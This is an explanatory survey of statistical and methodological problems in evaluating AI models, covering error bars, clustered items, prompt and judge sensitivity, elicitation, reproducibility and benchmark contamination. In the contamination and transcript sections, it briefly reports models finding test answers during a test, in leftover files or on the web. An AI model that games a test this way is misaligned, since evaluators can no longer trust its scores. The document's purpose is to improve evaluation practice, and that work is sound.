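# Reliable evaluation of AI models: statistical error, prompt sensitivity, contamination and saturation

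## What does an evaluation score estimate, and how large is its error?

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that testers give to the model under fixed conditions and then score. An item might be a multiple-choice question in chemistry, a bug to repair in a real software project, or a practice network to break into. A benchmark is an evaluation that researchers reuse across models to compare their scores. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation. It presents each item to the model, gives the model tools such as a calculator or a command line, and collects the answers for grading. The result is usually a single percentage.

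The usefulness of that percentage depends on the test's reliability and validity. A test is reliable if repeating it would give about the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. A reliable test can be invalid. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME problems may give stable scores but, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), fail to predict how well a model handles larger numbers. One way to check validity is to compare scores on related tests. Scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together across models, and should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a test of something else. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity, and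 *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to language models.

Benchmark papers often omit evidence of validity, and they omit statistical checks on their results even more often. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. They found that 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence of validity, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so these figures describe academic practice better than industry practice.

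These habits now matter legally because Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) found little technical clarity on how to do this comprehensively and reliably. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

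Reuel and colleagues state that a model that does something during a test can do it, but a model that doesn't may either lack the ability or have an ability that the test failed to bring out. Tests of behaviour therefore give only a lower bound on what a model might do. This is a problem for safety work, where the reassuring result is usually that the model fails the test. The same researchers list prompt sensitivity (a score that shifts with the wording of the question) as a reason why tests miss abilities, and contamination (the model getting answers by some route other than working them out) as a further difficulty. Other researchers add saturation, where a test has become too easy to tell the best models apart, and statistical error. Statistical error makes even the lower bound uncertain, because chance can raise a score as well as lower it.

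### The standard error and its two parts

The standard treatment comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who brought to language models what other experimental sciences do as routine. It starts from an assumption: the items in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of items that would have served equally well. The evaluator wants the model's average over that population. The average on the benchmark is an estimate of it, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two. With n independent items it equals the square root of the variance of the item scores divided by n. For items that are simply right or wrong, and a share p right, this becomes

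SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A model that gets 72% of 500 items right has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so it runs from about 68% to 76%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

Omitting error bars does the most harm when safety policies attach consequences to a fixed score, as many do. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a threshold of 25% correct above which a model counts as worrying, and ask whether 24.9% is then harmless and 25.1% risky. On 1,000 items, the standard error near 25% is about 1.4 points, seven times the gap between those two scores.

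Miller splits the variance into the sum of two parts, question noise and answer noise. Question noise arises because some items are harder than others for a given model, so a different draw of items would have given a different average. Answer noise arises because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Only adding more items reduces question noise, but an evaluator can also reduce answer noise by having the model answer each item several times and averaging that item's scores.

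How much repeated answers help depends on the mix of question noise and answer noise. Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly across items, from 0 to 1. Question noise then contributes a variance of 1/12 per item and answer noise 1/6. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. An analyst who pools 2,000 answers to 500 items as though they were 2,000 independent observations will get a standard error that is too small. For multiple-choice tests without written-out reasoning, scoring each item by the probability that the model assigns to the correct option eliminates answer noise.

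Miller advises against removing answer noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that governs how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature zero the model (nearly) always gives the same answer, so answer noise vanishes, but the variance between items can rise. In the evenly spread example, applied to true/false items, the model now always answers correctly the items it used to get right 60% of the time, and never those it got right 40% of the time. The variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the earlier total variance with a single answer per item, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging several answers to each item. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances of success are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

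### Items that come in families

All of this assumes independent items, and many benchmarks do not have them. Reading-comprehension tests put several questions to one passage. Multilingual tests translate one question into many languages. A model that misreads the passage tends to get the whole group wrong, so ten questions about it carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. The remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds to the ordinary variance the products of deviations for every pair of items in the same group. If items within a group are unrelated, the extra term comes to about zero. If they always succeed or fail together, each group counts as one observation. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models:

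| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (translated arithmetic) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP an analyst who ignored the passages would think the score three times as precise as it is.

Test makers increasingly generate items from templates, and Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects the error in a score. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and repeatedly drew 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in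 both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true value only 51% of the time.

Grouped questions increase a score's error more when results within each group are more alike. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository explains only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories give an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random. Methods that account for clustering also become unreliable when there are very few groups, because the data then give little information about how much groups differ. Qiu estimates that difference from earlier systems' published results on the same benchmark, which worked well for a typical new system and less well for unusual ones.

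### Comparing two models

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. Suppose model A scores 72% and model B 68% on the same 500 items. The naive method treats the two scores as independent and combines their standard errors, 2.0 and 2.1 points, as the square root of the sum of squares. The 4-point difference then has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval from −1.7 to 9.7, so B could still be the better model.

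But both models faced the same items, and models tend to find the same items hard. A paired comparison takes the difference in score on each item and calculates the error of those differences. The formula subtracts a term for the correlation r between the two models' item scores:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B ).

With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.6, so A's lead is now statistically significant even though the answers are the same. A correlation of that size corresponds to roughly 308 items that both models solve and 108 that neither does. Those 416 items cannot help to rank the models, and pairing stops their difficulty from adding noise. The ranking depends on the other 84, of which A alone solves about 52 and B alone about 32.

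Pairing cancels only the variation that the two models share. The random variation in their answers is independent, so this answer noise remains in full and may be most of the error left in a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested this on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise was typically larger than question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the question part of the standard error was usually less than half the answer part. Between two versions of one model in training, it was about a sixth of the answer part on SWE-bench Verified.

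With one answer per item and no pairing, HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, can separate two models scoring near 50% only if they differ by about 11 points. Either averaging several answers per item or pairing lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The pattern does not hold everywhere, since question noise dominated on the code-reasoning test CRUXEval at a temperature of 0.2. Total noise there was about the same as at 0.8, as one would expect from Miller's argument about temperature. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers and did not adjust for clusters of related items, so the ratios may differ on tests that contain them.

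Wang's data also show that on many benchmarks the paired error of a difference is close to the ordinary error of a single score, so readers of other people's tables can use the second as a rough estimate of the first. In the example above, this gives 2.0 points, against 1.8 from the full calculation. A common mistake is to run the same items several times and report the spread of the results as the whole error, when it measures only answer noise. If A gets 50 of 100 true/false items right and B gets 52, and both always repeat their answers, the spread between runs is zero, but that doesn't justify concluding that B is better.

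Comparing many models on a leaderboard makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared items and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations, but in only 4% after a standard correction for multiple tests. Among six real models of similar strength on 1,497 items, five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

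An evaluator can do the same arithmetic in advance, to find out whether a test is big enough to be worth running. This is power analysis. Miller gives the number of items needed as

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the question noise left after pairing, σ² is each model's answer noise and K the number of answers per item. The two z values add up to 2.8 if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real difference. With ω² at 1/9 and no answer noise, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 items. (The 1/9 looks like a slip. Evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5, the assumptions Miller states, give 1/12, and about 727 items.)

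The formula gives reason for caution about the result above for models A and B. If A's true lead is 4 points, a test of 500 items with one answer each has only about a 60% chance of finding the lead statistically significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 820 items.

### Which items does the score stand for?

Miller's population of equally suitable items is an assumption that an evaluator may not want to make. Someone who cares only whether a model can pass one published examination need not consider questions that are not on it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the items that could have been in it. The best estimate of both may be the same percentage,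 but the errors differ because question noise affects only generalized accuracy.

The NIST team tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes noise from the choice of questions, which is fixed for a given benchmark. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, though repeated answers can narrow them. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on questions of that kind in general.

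Generalized linear mixed models narrowed the intervals further. They fit all the results together, estimating an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item. This takes more assumptions than computing an average, though analysts can partly check them against the data. The method also shows where the noise comes from. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. Their answers to each item were more consistent on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more from item to item. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would do best to add items to the penguin task and collect repeated answers to the same items on the fallacy task.

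*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much the choice of target can matter. It ranks 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test that covers 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when every answer was treated as a separate observation. When the subjects were instead treated as a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, the scores stayed the same, but the intervals widened and overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. For a claim about a general ability, such as the ability to help with dangerous biology, the wider interval is normally the right one, because the concern extends beyond the particular questions in the test.

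### Small tests

The advice to use a thousand items is little help with the tests that now matter most, because demanding tasks are expensive to write and run. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual interval is unsound for tests this small, because it relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In their simulations of models with known success rates, a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

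The formula fails when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, because the estimated standard error is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, a 1927 formula for proportions, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. Both take only a few lines of code. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task in a safety test, the usual interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's runs from 0% to about 16%, so the result is weaker evidence of safety than the usual interval suggests.

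Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works for benchmarks with thousands of items, so they disagree with Miller only about smaller ones. Even at 100 independent items, coverage falls short by much less than Qiu found when families of items were ignored, where it fell to about half. However, the problems of small samples and grouped items compound. In the simulations of small tests with grouped items, Miller's clustered standard errors failed too, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

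The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, has gone furthest in that direction. A single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so its evaluators often have few results, spread unevenly over many kinds of task. HiBayES, the institute's statistical software, jointly represents attempts within items, items within subject areas, and subject areas within a model's overall ability. Its main method is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for an area with only a handful of results toward the average of related areas. The more results an area has, the more its estimate depends on its own data. Luettgau and colleagues report stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. HiBayES outputs a range of plausible success rates, with a probability for each, so a decision-maker can see how likely it is that a model's success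 rate has crossed a threshold such as 25%.

The gain over simpler methods varies. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that when the institute compared two models across several subject areas, HiBayES found differences similar to those from ordinary tests. It was more useful on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, where models solved some tasks every time and others never, a pattern that simple methods handle badly. HiBayES also assumes that related tasks resemble each other. If a model is unusually good at one dangerous task and mediocre at related ones, pooling could make the estimate for that task too low. More attempts at the task would correct this, if the evaluator has the resources to run them.

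## How much does the score depend on the prompt, the grader and the test setup?

The error bars discussed so far apply to a fixed prompt wording, grader and test harness. An evaluator has to choose all three, and a different reasonable choice can change the score.

A tiny change to a prompt can change a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a multiple-choice question asking which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. The model correctly chose dogs when a label in the prompt read "Answers", but changing only that label to "ANSWERS" made it choose chickens. To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers split its score for the right answer into contributions from groups of words. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together hardly moved (0.62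 to 0.61), but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", the combination most relevant to the question, fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across 50 open models, prompt sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a possible explanation for why a model responds differently to two prompts with the same meaning. To a first approximation, the difference between the log-probabilities the model gives the right answer under each prompt is at most the distance between its internal representations of the prompts, multiplied by how steeply its output changes with those representations. Image classifiers tend to bring their representations of pictures of the same kind of object closer together as they process them. The language models that Liu and Chu tested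 moved equivalent prompts further apart from layer to layer, so the upper limit on the difference stayed high. Forcing the distance to zero at one layer reduced the sensitivity. The largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters, so the mechanism may differ in leading models.

### Rewording the same question

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts, and found that accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between equivalent formats, a much-quoted result that Sadrieh (2026) recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Other researchers found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the largest Llama 2 chat model. Both figures are worst cases from models that are now several generations old.

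*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. It altered the prompts of eight established benchmarks in four ways: damaging words with typos, splits and extra spaces; padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines; adding context such as a persona; and paraphrasing the question. In a checked sample, 99.8% of the altered items kept everything needed to answer them. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

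| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline loss of about 21% comes from one small model under one kind of alteration. Still, the two commercial models lost about as much from damaged words as the open ones did. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when allowed to reason step by step, but it still lost an average of 2.4 points to the most harmful word-level changes, down from 2.8.

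A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it overstates how unstable the rankings are. Rank correlations, where 1 means an unchanged order, are more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, they were 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation, and 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or newlines.

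If the prompt can change the ranking, a developer who picks the prompt has some control over the ranking. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested this on six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort them by meaning. They used language models to generate about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 datasets. By choosing among these prompts, they could put any of the six models first, including the one that came last with the default prompts, but only by giving its rivals their worst prompts. When the rivals kept the defaults, picking one model's best prompts moved it from fifth place to third. All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the prompt.

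### Errors that more items do not reduce

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the prompt and the grader as further sources of error, alongside question noise and answer noise, and calls the sum total evaluation error. The grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. With the smaller terms left out, the variance of a score from N items, V prompts and M judges is

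Var ≈ σ²_item / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_judge / M + σ²_item×prompt / (N·V) + σ²_item×judge / (N·M).

Adding items shrinks every term except the second and third. An evaluator who uses one prompt and one judge on an ever larger test gets an ever narrower interval, but it closes in on the average for that prompt and that judge. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals based on one prompt and one judge contained the target value only 78% of the time. (The target was the average over Messing's own five prompts and three judges, so the figure measures agreement with that panel, not with the truth.)

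Suppose a test of 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.4 points, and scores under different prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points. With one prompt, the total standard error is √(1.4² + 3²), or 3.3 points. Quadrupling the number of items only lowers it to 3.1. Using ten prompts on the original items lowers it to 1.7, provided the prompts are independent draws from the population of prompts the evaluator cares about. Ten light edits of one template would not be independent draws, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total would be 2.6 points.

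Estimates of how much prompts matter differ widely. On MMLU, the knowledge test, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance in results to the altered prompts. Messing attributes 2.7% to prompts on the same benchmark, where scores under four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Much of the disagreement arises because the two percentages measure different things. Romanou and colleagues count every item whose result changes with the wording, even when changes in opposite directions cancel out and the average score hardly moves. Sadrieh found this pattern in four other models. How well a phrasing suited a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability per example, and a single phrasing was rarely best or worst throughout. Testing on more items reduces this item×prompt term. Romanou and colleagues also used harsher alterations, and because they ran each condition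 once, their figure may include random variation in the answers.

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the grading and not from the model. A grader that accepts only a letter marks a full-sentence answer wrong even when it is correct. In Messing's MMLU data, a fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. Messing excluded that wording, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. A study that matches answers rigidly could therefore report high sensitivity that mostly reflects format. Grading can't explain all of the sensitivity, though. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), rewording a request can make an AI agent take different actions, which happens before any grading.

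For agents, the harness is also part of the setup. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands to a computer. Its leaderboard gives intervals that count only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and these separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses and found that some models suited some harnesses better than others, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. After including this and the choice of tasks, none of the 16 pairs had separate intervals. (Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, but the published ones were plainly too narrow.)

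### LLM judges

Open-ended answers can't be checked against an answer key, and the choice of judge can affect their scores far more than prompt wording does. Messing had three LLM judges grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, where Messing also works. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between judges about particular responses for 16.7%, and the interaction between judge and prompt for 12.4%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Most responses were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about a borderline 6%, which are the cases that matter in a safety test. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would cut it by only a further 5%.

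Averaging over judges does not remove an error that they all share. If all three are too lenient, so is their average, and finding that out takes human graders. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check judges against human grades on a representative sample. The network is a group of government bodies from ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. *Best Practice* also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct the whole score. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers, and people regrade a random 200 of them. If their pass rate on those 200 is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's, the corrected score is 74%. Its precision depends heavily on how many answers people regraded and how often they disagreed with the judge, so human grading is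 still needed.

Developers can also exploit noise from judges and prompts. Before Llama 4 came out, its developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Even if all the variants had been equally good, the best of 27 noisy scores would have been too high. Messing estimates this inflation in Elo points, the site's rating scale, which comes from chess. At a typical number of votes, the best score would be about 10 points too high with human voters, 41 if a single judge and prompt replaced them, and 7 with three judges and five prompts.

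### Ordinary performance and best performance

Whether to average over prompts or look for the best one depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a model for customer service wants to know the model's average performance on the prompts customers will write, typos included. A government asking whether a model could help someone make a weapon wants to know the best performance a determined user could get from it. Such a user will try many prompts and keep the one that works, so an average over clumsy prompts would understate the danger.

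Evaluators adjust the instructions, tools, format and reasoning effort to get the best performance they can from a model, a process called elicitation. The same conditions may not suit every model. The International Network points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it shows little about what it could do with a better one. It recommends grading all models the same way, while how far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the aim of the evaluation.

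Elicitation can also overstate an ability, for the same reason that publishing the best of 27 variants does. If ten equally good prompts get scores that differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the items three ways, drawing on the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour by hand on two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and compute the final score on the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at beforehand. They also record every setting they tried and dropped.

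Setting items aside for exploration and tuning makes the final score less precise. If only a quarter of a 500-item test remains for the final score, the standard error doubles, from 2 points to 4 for a model that gets 72% right. On a test with 75 tasks, the final set would have about 19, so an evaluator might reasonably prefer to tune on other, similar tasks. The International Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items for exploration and tuning usually matters more.

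Even with the best prompt, the score depends on how much computing the model may use. The International Network's guide cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on cyber tasks, in which success rates were higher with larger compute budgets. Failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if an attacker could use a larger one. The score also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Which figure to report depends on the threat, since an attacker who can easily try again and can recognise success needs only one successful attempt.

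Evaluators also need to know why a model failed, which the score does not show. The model may have lacked the ability, misread the instructions, put a correct answer in the wrong format or refused to help without saying so. Most scoring schemes count a refusal as a failure, so a model with strong safeguards can look incapable of something it could do if someone bypassed them. The International Network tells evaluators to read transcripts, the full records of what a model did, starting with failed runs and odd results, and to note whether safeguards were on. Transcripts can also reveal that a model found the answers during the test. When there are many transcripts, the Network suggests searching for typical refusal phrases or having a language model scan them, then checking a sample of the scanner's findings by hand. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for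 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, have published joint guidance on transcript analysis.

### Reproducing a score

Many choices affect a score, so other people can reproduce it only if they know what those choices were. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates, the scoring rules and the settings for randomness and reasoning effort. They should also keep complete logs of both the tested model and any LLM judge.

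Identical settings can produce different outputs, even at temperature zero. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. When two possible next words are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ. Messing cites a study in which such effects gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine points at temperature zero. Providers may also serve the same model with numbers stored at lower precision, a shorter input limit or a faulty conversation template. An evaluator who sees only the final percentage may mistake the effects of any of these for a weaker model. The International Network recommends comparing results on a few items with published ones before the main run, and investigating large discrepancies.

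NIST released draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item as well as averages. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation due to prompt format or the task environment. NIST has apparently not issued a final version, and the International Network's guide still cited the draft in July. In November NIST released another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is how much more people can do with AI than with,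 say, a web search.

Princeton University's response to AI 800-2 argues that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy and that evaluators should also measure the reliability of the model, as distinct from that of the test: whether the model behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does fail. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks, but only one of them always fails on the same tasks. Users can avoid giving that agent the tasks it fails, but they can't do this with the other agent because its failures change each time.

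The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily between models released in early 2024 and those released in late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. If the key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the correct answer looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

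## Did the model have access to the answers, and can anyone tell?

A model may also score well because its training data included the answers. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of this concern. The tasks are real bugs from popular open-source projects, and AI developers often train models on those projects' code, which may include the fixes.

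Whether prior access counts as contamination depends on what the test is for. If a model learned medicine from published case reports, that doesn't contaminate a test of medical knowledge. But if the test is meant to show whether the model can diagnose unfamiliar cases, and the questions come from those same reports, the score is misleading.

### Five routes to the answers

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways a model can get access to test answers, ordered so that each can occur despite the remedy for the previous one. For example, a test might ask which gene causes a patient's disease. If its makers publish the questions and answers, a web crawl can add them to a model's training data. The remedy is a held-out set of items that the makers keep from developers and the public. But if the makers wrote those items from published case reports,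 the reports are probably in the training data, and the model can recall a report instead of working out the answer.

The makers could then control their sources, for example by using only evidence from before anyone had identified the gene. That fails if the model's training data run past the discovery, because the data then include the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Using questions that nobody had answered when the training data ended would prevent this. But new questions may still follow a pattern that appears many times in the training data. Angulo and colleagues cite models that did well on newly written word problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. Evaluators can check for this by altering questions without changing the ability they require, and reporting scores on both versions. A model can also find the answers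 during the test, in leftover files or on the web, which controlling the training data doesn't prevent.

A held-out set stops only the leak of the items themselves. Models can still get useful information from source documents, later news, similar items or the test environment. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, which found many passages that meant the same as benchmark items. The researchers then trained models on artificial duplicates at the rate they had found. Scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 points on items the researchers had held out. A benchmark maker who publishes half the items therefore can't assume that scores on the secret half are free of contamination.

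Readers of a published score can rarely tell which routes the evaluator closed. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents (developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluation reports) and kept 38 for the analysis. For one evaluation in each, the coders recorded whether the document reported eight details fully, partly or not at all. One was the elicitation budget, meaning the harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluators combined them. Of the documents, 13% reported all of this, though 92% reported at least some. Only 5% fully described controls against test items in the training data, and no document covered all five routes.

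The two coders often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored between 0.00 and 0.35 across the eight questions, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated part of the work, their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.84. The zeros are partly due to the statistic, which is unreliable when nearly every document gets the same code. But on the question about elicitation budgets, the coders gave the same code only 48% of the time, and one of the paper's authors settled the disputes, so the 13% is a rough figure. On the question about answers obtained during a test, ten of the last eighteen disagreements were about whether the risk applied to that evaluation at all.

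### Looking for traces

The simplest check is to search the training data for the test's own words. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of compact language models, describes a typical procedure. The developers indexed every run of five words or word pieces in the benchmark questions, then looked for training documents that shared many of these runs, giving more weight to rare ones. They compared the answers as well as the questions. They also searched the fine-tuning data by meaning, counting a passage as a match only if its task was the same as the benchmark item's. All of this requires access to the training data, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

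Word-matching filters also miss reworded test items. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test items that these filters did not catch.

An evaluator who lacks the training data can reword the test and see whether the score falls. A model that memorised the original wording should do worse on the new version, and comparing each reworded item with its original keeps the statistical error small. But rewording can also lower the score of a model that never saw the test, as the altered prompts in *Brittlebench* did, so the evaluator needs to know how large that drop is. The method can also miss a model that trained on paraphrases of the test, because its score may not fall.

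Another test hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this far less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. The researchers suspect that models can guess some options from a pattern in the others, so supplying the hidden option doesn't prove that the model memorised the question.

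Likelihood tests use the probability a model gives to each word of an item. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities, but so does text that is simply easy to predict, so a single item shows little. A method called dataset inference pools many items and compares them with similar items that the model can't have seen. Evaluators can't apply likelihood tests directly to closed models that return only text, without probabilities.

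These detectors are unreliable even on open models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In 201 of 335 challenges (60%), the detectors correctly determined whether a model had trained on a particular part of a dataset.

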